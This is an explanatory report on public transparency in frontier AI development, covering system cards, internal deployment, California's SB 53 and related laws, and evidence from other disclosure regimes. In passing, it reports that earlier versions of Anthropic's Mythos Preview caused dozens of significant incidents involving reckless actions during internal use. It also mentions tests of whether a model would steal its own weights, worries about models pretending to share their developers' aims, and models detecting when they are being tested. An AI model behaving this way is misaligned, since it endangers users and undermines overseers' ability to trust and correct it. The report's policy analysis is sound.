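# Public Transparency as a Safeguard in AI Development: What Outsiders Need to Know About Capabilities, Safety Decisions and Whistleblowing

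## What outsiders can and cannot see of frontier AI development

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Laws define the term more exactly, usually by the computing power used in training and sometimes also by revenue. These companies build and test their models in private, and most of what outsiders know about a model's dangers comes from documents the company writes and releases when it chooses. Public transparency means making such information available to anyone, without requiring them to get permission or keep it secret.

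Outsiders can see fairly little of frontier AI development. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose, from training data to effects on the economy. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which revised many of its criteria and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. But most of the companies scored in both years also fell, Meta by 29 points and OpenAI by 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and what happens to a model once people are using it.

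### One model, from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a convenient example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains how the company reached that point. A system card is a report published with a model that covers its tests, abilities and safeguards. This one is more than 240 pages long, and the public got it only after Anthropic had made the decisions it discusses.

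Development starts with training, in which a developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and then adjusts its behaviour, saving snapshots along the way. During this stage Anthropic's staff saw signs that the model would be very capable, but the public had no way of knowing. Even the finished card describes the training data in only a few lines, as public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated.

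The early signs worried Anthropic enough to add a step before employees could use the model. With earlier models, employees could use a snapshot once the tests during training looked good. This time, a small group had 24 hours to test the model for misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against its developers' intentions. They ran about a dozen checks at once, including an attempt to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The group found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and employees across the company began using the model on 24 February.

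Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, often before or without public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) limits the term to systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. The wider definition fits the danger better, because a compromised model doing AI research could skew safety findings, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successors' training data whether or not it is also on sale.

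Internal use is the hardest stage of AI development to see from outside. Once a model is released, users report faults, researchers and rivals study it, and journalists write about it, all outside the company's control. As Kwon and Casper point out, internal use produces no such signals. Yet companies often run models internally with fewer safeguards and with permission to change code or start training runs. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) raises the possibility that a company could keep a model for internal use and never release it.

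Mythos Preview's worst behaviour appeared at this stage. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions, and acknowledged that it had not known how risky those versions were when it began using them. The 24-hour review had missed the problem, partly because its tests could not simulate long sessions on networked computers.

For a month the public did not know that the model existed, and then it found out by accident. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had left a draft announcement among close to 3,000 unpublished files in an unsecured, searchable data store. Anthropic blamed human error, confirmed that it was testing a new model, and said that "early access customers" were already trying it. At some point before the April announcement, it also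 gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations.

The last step is the decision to release the model. Companies take into account a safety framework, a published document that describes which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches certain levels of capability. These levels, called capability thresholds, trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another is the ability to speed up AI research enough to achieve two years of progress in one.

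A safety determination is a company's decision that a model is below a threshold, or is safe enough to use or release. At Anthropic, specialists write up the evidence, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides. For Mythos Preview, the company concluded that catastrophic risk remained low and that the model was below the research threshold, though it held the second conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". The model's abilities had exceeded what many objectively scored tests could measure, so the company had to rely on trend lines and staff impressions. Outsiders could first read this reasoning 42 days after internal use began.

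Anthropic gave access to the model only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. It later released a successor in two forms: Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners. Risk assessments can also change. In the card for the 5.1 versions of these models, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent disclosures of incidents had made it less certain.

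AI companies have not always published a system card when they released a model. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

### Who the outsiders are

Outsiders use information about a model in different ways. Researchers can check whether a company's tests support its conclusion, and sometimes the tests do not. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who reviewed OpenAI's published biology tests for its o1-preview model and could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk. Specialists in other fields can use the information to prepare for new risks. For example, if a model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, people who work on biosecurity need to know early.

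Journalists and watchdog groups mostly compare what a company promised with what it did, so they need dates and old versions of documents more than test data. The late Gemini report was a story only because Google had committed to publishing such reports.

Customers can decide what to use a model for. Anthropic urged the partners who got Mythos Preview not to use it where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse. Customers can follow that advice only if they know about the model's reckless actions. Governments are customers too, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists buying AI as one of three reasons they need information about it, along with designing policy and enforcing it.

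Even inside an AI company, few employees see everything it does. A published commitment gives them a specific standard for judging its conduct, so an employee with a concern can report a possible breach rather than only an opinion.

Legislators need to know what there is to regulate. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act left out foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites this as an example of officials being caught off guard. Regulators can do more with information than other outsiders, since they may be able to order further tests or penalise a company. Kolt and colleagues want any government body that receives this information to have secure systems, technical competence, the legal authority to act, and independence, and they concede that governments will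 need time to develop these.

The general public has little use for raw test results, but it can vote, press for laws and refuse to buy. It also has a claim to be told about AI systems even when telling it has no practical use, because, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, nobody can opt out of these systems' effects on society once they are in wide use.

### Telling everyone or telling an official

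A company can inform some outsiders but not others through confidential reporting, which means giving information to an official body or a chosen reviewer who may not publish it freely. Kolt and colleagues designed a system based on this kind of reporting. Governments would receive everything, including descriptions of upcoming training runs. Independent experts would receive the material on risks, incidents and safeguards, and so would other developers that contributed their own reports. The general public is not on the list of recipients. One advantage of this arrangement is that a security agency can act on news of a dangerous new hacking ability without also telling hackers. Another is that companies will hand over more if their rivals cannot read their plans.

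Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often prioritize disclosure to the public, because government resources are limited and citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to spot the harm a technology does. They allow that a government agency or a certified auditor is sometimes the better recipient. Charnock and colleagues would divide the information by level of detail. The public would get summaries of what internal models do and how the company monitors them, while regulators and trusted reviewers would get specifics, such as how much computing power goes to internal use.

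Confidential reporting loses little if a trained official with the full file is the person most likely to notice a problem, but it works poorly if noticing the problem takes many people who each know something different, because only a few may read the file. A compromise that gives officials the full details and the public a summary looks fair, but it leaves outside researchers with the kind of disclosure they are least able to check.

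### The SB 1047 veto and the four proposals

Developers made promises about transparency before 2024, for instance to the Biden White House. Transparency became a central proposal in American AI policy after a stronger one, California state senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, failed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to have a way to turn them off and to submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety.

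Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. That month he asked three scholars to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The study produced the report by Bommasani and colleagues, who took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information and others get the means to check it. California's next attempt, SB 53, which has the word "transparency" in its title, became law in September 2025.

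Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo had got there sooner. Ball, a policy analyst, was a critic of SB 1047. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April after losing hope that it would handle advanced AI responsibly, supported it. Sixteen days after the veto they published a joint article, Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), with four measures that governments could impose or companies could adopt by themselves:

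1. Disclosure of capabilities in development. When a company first observes a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan, it informs the public that the capability exists, without explaining how it got there. The federal AI Safety Institute could pass on the news and leave out the company's name.
2. Disclosure of training goals. Companies publish the document that sets out how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's model spec. Users can then tell an intended behaviour from a fault, and citizens can learn which principles the systems around them are supposed to follow.
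3. Publication of safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Companies could remove sensitive passages first, and no regulator would have to approve the result. The purpose is to let outside scientists criticise it.
4. Whistleblower protections for employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks, with the text of SB 1047 as the starting point.

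Anthropic held back Mythos Preview largely because the model could find and exploit flaws in software, and stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision. A duty to disclose that depends on the company's own safety plan might therefore never have applied to the ability that mattered most.

The third, a safety case, can be a demanding document in other industries, but the proposal asked for less. On a podcast about the article, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, Kokotajlo explained that for a model like GPT-4 a single paragraph would do, saying that the system was not clever enough to cause the disasters people feared. He expected the document to grow as models improved and the public asked harder questions. At OpenAI he had often raised the worry that a model might only pretend to share its developers' aims.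 Some colleagues took it seriously, some already had an answer and some thought it silly. These discussions stayed in the company cafeteria, though academics could have contributed if they had been public.

Beyond the four measures, Ball and Kokotajlo wanted different things. Ball favoured a few years of the industry largely governing itself, with good public information to keep its incentives sound. He called the whistleblower protections essential because, without government audits, employees would have to reveal that a company had broken its published plan. Kokotajlo wanted regulation that would move decisions about frontier AI from the companies to the government and the people, and he saw transparency as the groundwork for it. In the article, both feared that companies could build systems with world-changing capabilities more or less in secret. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, liked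 the proposals but doubted that companies would consistently follow them in good faith, and thought the law should also require third-party testing.

Agreeing that companies should disclose more does not settle which disclosures would reveal a problem in time to act on it, or whether they should go to the public or to an authority that can demand the records a company has not disclosed.

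## How disclosure leads to problems being found and corrected

Disclosure corrects a problem with an AI model only if four things happen in order. The company publishes a fact that bears on the problem, someone competent reads it, that reader recognises that something is wrong, and someone with power acts. That person might be a regulator who orders a change, a large customer who threatens to leave, or a manager who would rather fix the fault than defend it.

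American governments have relied on disclosure rules since at least the food and drug law of 1906, and researchers have studied many that failed. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes an "action cycle" in which customers notice and understand new information and change what they buy, and companies notice the change and respond by reducing the risk. The cycle breaks easily because customers may not care or may have no alternative, and companies may not understand why customers left. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies, including those for company accounts, nutrition labels and school report cards, and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users.

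Even good information may go unused if nobody routinely reads it. In *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) examined eight major policies and concluded that disclosure works only when it becomes part of the everyday decisions of both the people who use the information and the organisations that publish it. A hospital buying an AI system, for instance, would have to check the system card as routinely as it checks the price.

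Each step could fail for an AI model. A company might leave a worrying test out of its system card, or put it on page 180, where the few people who could judge it never read it. A specialist might read it and still be unable to tell what it means, as happened to the analyst who reviewed OpenAI's biology tests for o1-preview. Or the specialist might find a real mistake, write about it, and get no answer.

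### An illustrative calculation

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a company's safety report contains a flaw, and each independent reader has a 5% chance of spotting it. Each reader then has a 95% chance of missing it, and the chance that ten readers all miss it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. So there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten finds the flaw. With a hundred readers, that chance rises to about 99%.

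Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the published material doesn't reveal the flaw, for example because the company left out the relevant test. Extra readers don't help in that case, so even a hundred readers have only about a 70% chance of finding the flaw. If someone with power acts on half of the flaws that readers find, the chance of a correction is about 35%.

In general, the chance of a correction is *v* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] × *a*, where *v* is the chance that the flaw is visible in what the company published, *p* is the chance that one reader spots a visible flaw, *n* is the number of readers, and *a* is the chance that someone acts once a reader has found it. With *p* fixed at 5%, the results look like this:

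| Readers | Chance the flaw is visible | Chance someone acts | Found | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 50% | 28% | 14% |
| 100 | 70% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 100 | 90% | 50% | 89% | 45% |
| 100 | 70% | 80% | 70% | 56% |

Going from 10 readers to 100 helps a lot, but going from 100 to 1,000 makes almost no difference. By then, the only ways to get more problems corrected are to publish more of the information that matters or to make it more likely that someone acts on what readers find.

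The calculation overstates how many flaws a large audience will find, because real readers are not independent. They went to similar universities and look for similar mistakes. Suppose half of all flaws are familiar ones that each reader has a 10% chance of spotting, and the other half need a speciality that none of the readers has. The average chance per reader is still 5%, but a hundred readers will find only about half of the flaws, even if the company has published everything.

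The same arithmetic applies to confidential reporting. An official body with ten readers and the complete file would find the flaw 40% of the time. It would correct more flaws than the hundred public readers in the example if it always acted on what it found, but far fewer than them if it acted only half the time.

### Companies that expect to be read

Disclosure can also work even if outsiders find no problems, because a company that expects competent readers may fix a fault before it publishes or take more care not to create one. Weil and colleagues mention chemical companies that had to disclose their toxic pollution and began to cut it before the press and public had responded.

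This effect has been measured in workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about workplaces whose fines after an inspection exceeded a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment, since workplaces just above it had probably behaved about as badly as those just below. The press releases led other workplaces to comply better and injure fewer people. One press release achieved the same improvement as 210 additional inspections would have. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, violations fell by 73% at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared the press releases more than the fines.

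A draft of the same paper (Johnson, 2017) compared areas with strong and weak labour unions. Workplaces improved a great deal where unions were strong, whether or not the workplaces themselves were unionised, and did not improve at all where unions were weak. It seems that employers changed their behaviour because they expected workers to use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Disclosure gives a company little reason to worry if the people who read it can't act against the company.

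Some companies respond to disclosure by trying to improve how they look. Weil and colleagues give the example of hospitals that must publish some measures of patient safety but not others. These hospitals may let the unpublished risks grow, or turn away high-risk patients who would worsen their published figures. An AI company could similarly avoid running a test whose result it would have to publish.

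The most famous success of disclosure is also in some doubt. A 1986 law created the Toxics Release Inventory, which required American companies to publish their releases of certain chemicals but not to reduce them. Releases appeared to fall, and legislators widely copied the idea. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* reviews the inventory and other environmental disclosure laws and concludes that such laws often fail to change what polluters do. The most promising ones work through legal mechanisms rather than persuasion or market pressure. The article also finds that the information mostly benefits small groups of sophisticated users, while people living near the pollution get little from it. This view is gloomier than that of Weil and colleagues, but it fits Johnson's result about unions.

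### Promising in advance: clinical trials

Trial registration, a form of disclosure in medicine, closely resembles an AI safety framework. A clinical trial measures many things, and researchers who choose what to emphasise after seeing the results can often find something that looks good. Registration is meant to stop this by having researchers enter the trial in a public, dated registry and declare which outcome they will judge the treatment by.

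*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, while all of the later ones had.

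Kaplan and Irvin warn that their design does not allow conclusions about cause, so it cannot establish that registration exposed a lot of useless treatments. They could rule out some other explanations, such as tougher comparisons in the later trials, since about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Because registration reached all of these trials at the same time, the data cannot be used to separate its effect from the effects of everything else that changed around 2000.

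Of the 25 later trials in the paper, 12 had a significant positive result on some heart-related measure other than the main one. Without a public commitment to the main outcome, nearly half of the trials might have been able to report a success. That makes this less prominent number better evidence of how registration works.

A registry is of little use unless somebody compares what researchers said they would measure with what they reported. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Each trial took them one to seven hours. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed correcting, such as a planned outcome that was missing or a new one that was not declared as new. Researchers had correctly reported only 76% of the main outcomes they had specified beforehand, so registration had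 not ended undisclosed changes to outcomes.

The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published most of its letters, after an average of 150 days. All five journals were listed as endorsing the reporting standard that the trials had breached. The information was public and competent readers had found the problem, but even if publishing a letter counts as action, the journals acted in only 40% of cases.

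Goldacre and colleagues also published their own working. Feedback on the data sheets alerted them to two errors among the 756 discrepancies they had recorded, and they acknowledged both.

### A grade in the window: restaurants

Disclosure can be much simpler than a 240-page system card. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month, the county had voted to make restaurants display a letter grade from their latest health inspection. Inspectors had been visiting for years, but now customers could see their assessment in the restaurant's window.

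*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) tracked inspection scores and revenue at 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California. Inspection scores rose by about 5% after letter grades for hygiene were introduced. Before then, a restaurant's hygiene score had made no difference to its revenue, but afterwards a restaurant with an A earned 5% more on average than one with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

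The hospital figure was important because scores can rise either because kitchens get cleaner or because inspectors become more lenient. The drop in hospitalizations suggested that kitchens had become cleaner. The finding became the standard evidence that simple disclosure works, and *Full Disclosure* relied on it. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades.

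Jin and Leslie's finding that restaurant grading reduced food-borne illness in Los Angeles was probably wrong. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, had believed it and were planning a trial of grading in Seattle when they noticed how erratic hospital figures for food-borne illness are. They extended the Los Angeles records from 5 years to 26 and added reports of illnesses that had not led to hospital admission. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, apparently because of contamination at a single egg ranch. The outbreak was already fading by 1998. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had largely spared, so its decline could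 have looked like an effect of the grades.

Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other southern counties and found the same apparent effect, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy at the time. In Orange County, which had no grades, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. When they corrected the statistical model, the effect of grading disappeared.

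In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, but it would be odd for the grades to help Orange County more than Los Angeles, which introduced them.

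Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so these still stand. But without the hospital figures, more lenient inspectors could again explain the higher scores. Ho had earlier studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions for *Fudging the Nudge*, and found weaknesses in how grading worked. The Transparency Policy Project, a Harvard group led by Fung, Graham and Weil, summarises two of them as grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Customers learn very little from an A if nearly every restaurant has one.

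How the information appears also matters. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to put hygiene scores on the pages people use to choose a restaurant. Intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning message on the worst restaurants' pages reduced intentions to buy by a further 9%, and restaurants that got a warning became less likely to get another.

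Scholars and officials cited the hospital finding for nearly 15 years before anyone re-examined it. Ho and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of getting hospital records. The paper had a large, expert audience, but the outbreak was hard to see in the five years of data it used.

### Known dangers: tobacco, oil and the early internet

Bommasani and colleagues' report for California draws on older cases in which an industry knew about a danger and the public was still harmed.

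The energy industry failed to publish what it knew. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Researchers at ExxonMobil later forecast global warming quite accurately, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. An engineer warned the institute's private task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the risks.

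Tobacco companies hid their research as well, but by then the danger was publicly known. In 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. The companies tried to stop people from recognising what the evidence meant by paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty and supporting research organisations that would call for more studies. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The companies also weakened the government's response by lobbying for a single line on cigarette packets, which from 1966 warned that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to release the documents, and a 1998 settlement cost them more than $200 billion over 25 years.

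Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but insufficient, so they call for "trust but verify". The tobacco case supports this well. The energy case is less clear, because the companies' forecasts agreed with public forecasts by academic scientists. Earlier disclosure would mainly have revealed that the companies believed the forecasts too. That might still have mattered a great deal, since a public controversy is hard to keep up when everyone knows that both sides agree.

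The early internet's security problems went uncorrected even though nobody hid them. A 1976 article in a computing journal described 339 computer crimes and warned that most operating systems were too complex and disorganised to secure easily. Twelve years later a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of control and compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. The authorities prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses his program had exploited remained. Experts had read and understood the warnings, but nobody with the power to rebuild the system did so.

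The California report also gives three more successful examples: pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. All three depend on binding rules. Regulators evaluate pesticides and fine people who misuse them, and the US government required American carmakers to install seat belts from 1968. These are good examples of industries thriving under safety rules, but they are not evidence that disclosure works on its own. Weil and colleagues recommend banning a substance, such as mercury in food, rather than relying on disclosure that would leave some people exposed to an unacceptable hazard.

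### What carries over to AI

Bommasani and colleagues add that they do not think AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies. Many AI companies have asked for more transparency and voluntarily published safety frameworks. But disclosure can fail even when no one has bad motives. The medical journals that rejected the correction letters had no product to protect, and some of their editors misunderstood the standard they had endorsed.

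Trial registration is probably the most useful model for AI disclosure. A safety framework can serve as a registry entry if it lists the tests and the passing scores before the company has results, and if old versions remain available. The *COMPare* team accepted changes to a trial's outcomes as long as the researchers declared them. Under the same rule, an AI company could replace a bad test, and outsiders could see that it had done so.

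Even when an AI company keeps its promise to run a test and publish the score, readers may not know whether the model is safe. Heart researchers agree on what counts as a death or a stroke, but AI researchers do not agree on how to measure whether a model is dangerous. Models can also often detect when they are being tested, as Bommasani and colleagues note. Weil and colleagues cite the lack of agreed measures as a reason to look for a policy other than disclosure.

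Restaurants also have the advantage of being graded by outsiders, and OSHA's press releases reported what a government inspector had found. A system card mostly reports what a company found when it examined itself. If grades can drift upwards when an outside inspector awards them, there is at least as much reason to worry when a company assesses itself.

Customer pressure may do less to correct problems in AI than in restaurants. People who choose a clean restaurant protect themselves, but if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have used the model. As with pollution, the people at risk have to act through politics, the courts or campaign groups. Employees may have more influence than customers. Johnson's results suggest that publicity works best when workers can penalise a company for bad behaviour, and AI companies depend heavily on researchers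 who could work elsewhere.

It will also be harder to tell whether disclosure is working in AI. Jin and Leslie had thousands of restaurants to study, and economists still argued about the result two decades after the policy began. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and the disasters people most fear from AI may happen once or never, so nobody will be able to compare their rate before and after a disclosure law.

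Finally, the other industries had more time to correct mistakes. Drugs stay on the market for years, so a correction that takes *The Lancet* 150 days to print can still change what doctors prescribe. For six weeks, only Anthropic could read its reasons for considering Mythos Preview safe, so the public could not have caught a mistake in them during that time.

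## What the laws make public and what goes only to officials

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It was in force during the six weeks when only Anthropic could read its reasons for considering Mythos Preview safe, but it did not require the company to publish those reasons while the model stayed inside the company. For that period, the law required only periodic summaries of the risks, which go to a state office that keeps them confidential.

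New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which start to apply in January 2027. The European Union's rules cover more companies and give officials more information, but guarantee less to the public.

### Who SB 53 covers

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025; online copy from AGORA) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Later training that modifies the model counts towards the total, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

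Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This spares small companies, but revenue doesn't reliably indicate what a company can build. A new company with billions of dollars in investment and no product on sale could train a frontier model without having to publish a safety framework or any risk assessment.

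The law also covers a narrow range of dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If an AI agent carried out a thousand unrelated thefts of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but each theft would fall far below the threshold, so a company could leave this danger out of every document the law requires it to write.

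### What SB 53 makes public

| What the developer provides | Which developers | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, with reasons for any major change | Large | Public |
| Basic facts about each new model | All | Public |
| Summary of each new model's risk assessments and their results | Large | Public |
| Summaries of risk from internal deployment | Large | Officials |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | All | Officials, with anonymised information for the public once a year |

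The safety framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside testers, the protection of model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which tests to run. On a literal reading, a company could meet the requirement on outside testers by explaining that it seldom uses them.

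The more important change is that a large developer must now follow its framework. Before SB 53, journalists who caught a company breaking a promise could embarrass it. Now the state can also sue it. But this gives companies a reason to make their promises vaguer, since it is hard to prove that a company has broken a vague one.

A company can also change its promises, but it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a major change, much like the *COMPare* team's rule for clinical trials. For up to 30 days, then, outsiders may be checking the company against a framework it has already dropped. The law doesn't require the company to keep the old version online, so somebody else has to save a copy.

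A company must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. Every frontier developer must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, as well as the developer's website and a way to contact it. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow the framework. A system card that contains all this satisfies the law. Google's delay in publishing its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably be illegal today, provided the model was above the computing threshold.

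The duty also applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. Under SB 53, each large developer explains in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial. Since companies update their models often, a narrow definition could keep many changes out of public view.

The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Internal use therefore doesn't trigger a public report, no matter how many employees use the model or how much of the company's research it does. It is less clear whether Anthropic owed the public a report in March, when "early access customers" were trying Mythos Preview. The answer depends on whether those customers were mainly testing the model or mainly using it.

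SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their framework. It isn't limited to the documents the law requires, so it would seem to apply to a blog post or an interview. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

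SB 53 partly fulfills the four proposals that Ball and Kokotajlo made in 2024. It protects some whistleblowers and requires summaries of risk assessments, though these could contain much less argument than a safety case. It doesn't require a company to publish its training goals, and the public learns about a new capability when the model is released rather than when the company first observes it.

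### What only officials see

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. They must do this every three months unless they set "another reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who specifically need them, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. According to the law, such documents could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident.

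Developers also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report on these incidents, with the details combined and the companies' names removed. It doesn't have to produce a similar report on internal deployment. The public will therefore know how a company says it handles the risks of internal use, but not what it found when it assessed them.

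Confidentiality would matter less if the office had to examine the summaries and could act on them. The law requires the office to review incident reports but not the summaries. It also gives the office no power to demand the full assessment, order another test or stop a company from using a model. The office therefore has very little of the legal authority that Kolt and colleagues had in mind.

### Penalties

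Only California's attorney general can sue over a breach of these duties. Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a banned statement or departing from their framework. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law but face no civil penalty for neglecting them.

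A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to it, and a much smaller share for the leading ones. The fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about when to release a model. A lawsuit could still hurt a company through publicity, as OSHA's press releases did, and would let the attorney general demand documents the company had not disclosed.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

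| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Required outside check | None | None | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluators for most new models |
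| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions and divides information between the public and officials in nearly the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' required frameworks identical, but Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, the evaluation group METR's guide for AI companies' staff, consider New York's more demanding.

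The text supports Kodama and Chen. The ten topics are the same, but a company in New York must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. How much detail is enough may depend on a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write regulations and will charge the large developers for its costs. The office must also agree to any departure from the three-month schedule for internal-risk summaries, and it can pass the summaries on to other government bodies. California's law allows officials to pass on reports of incidents and reports from employees, but doesn't mention passing on the summaries.

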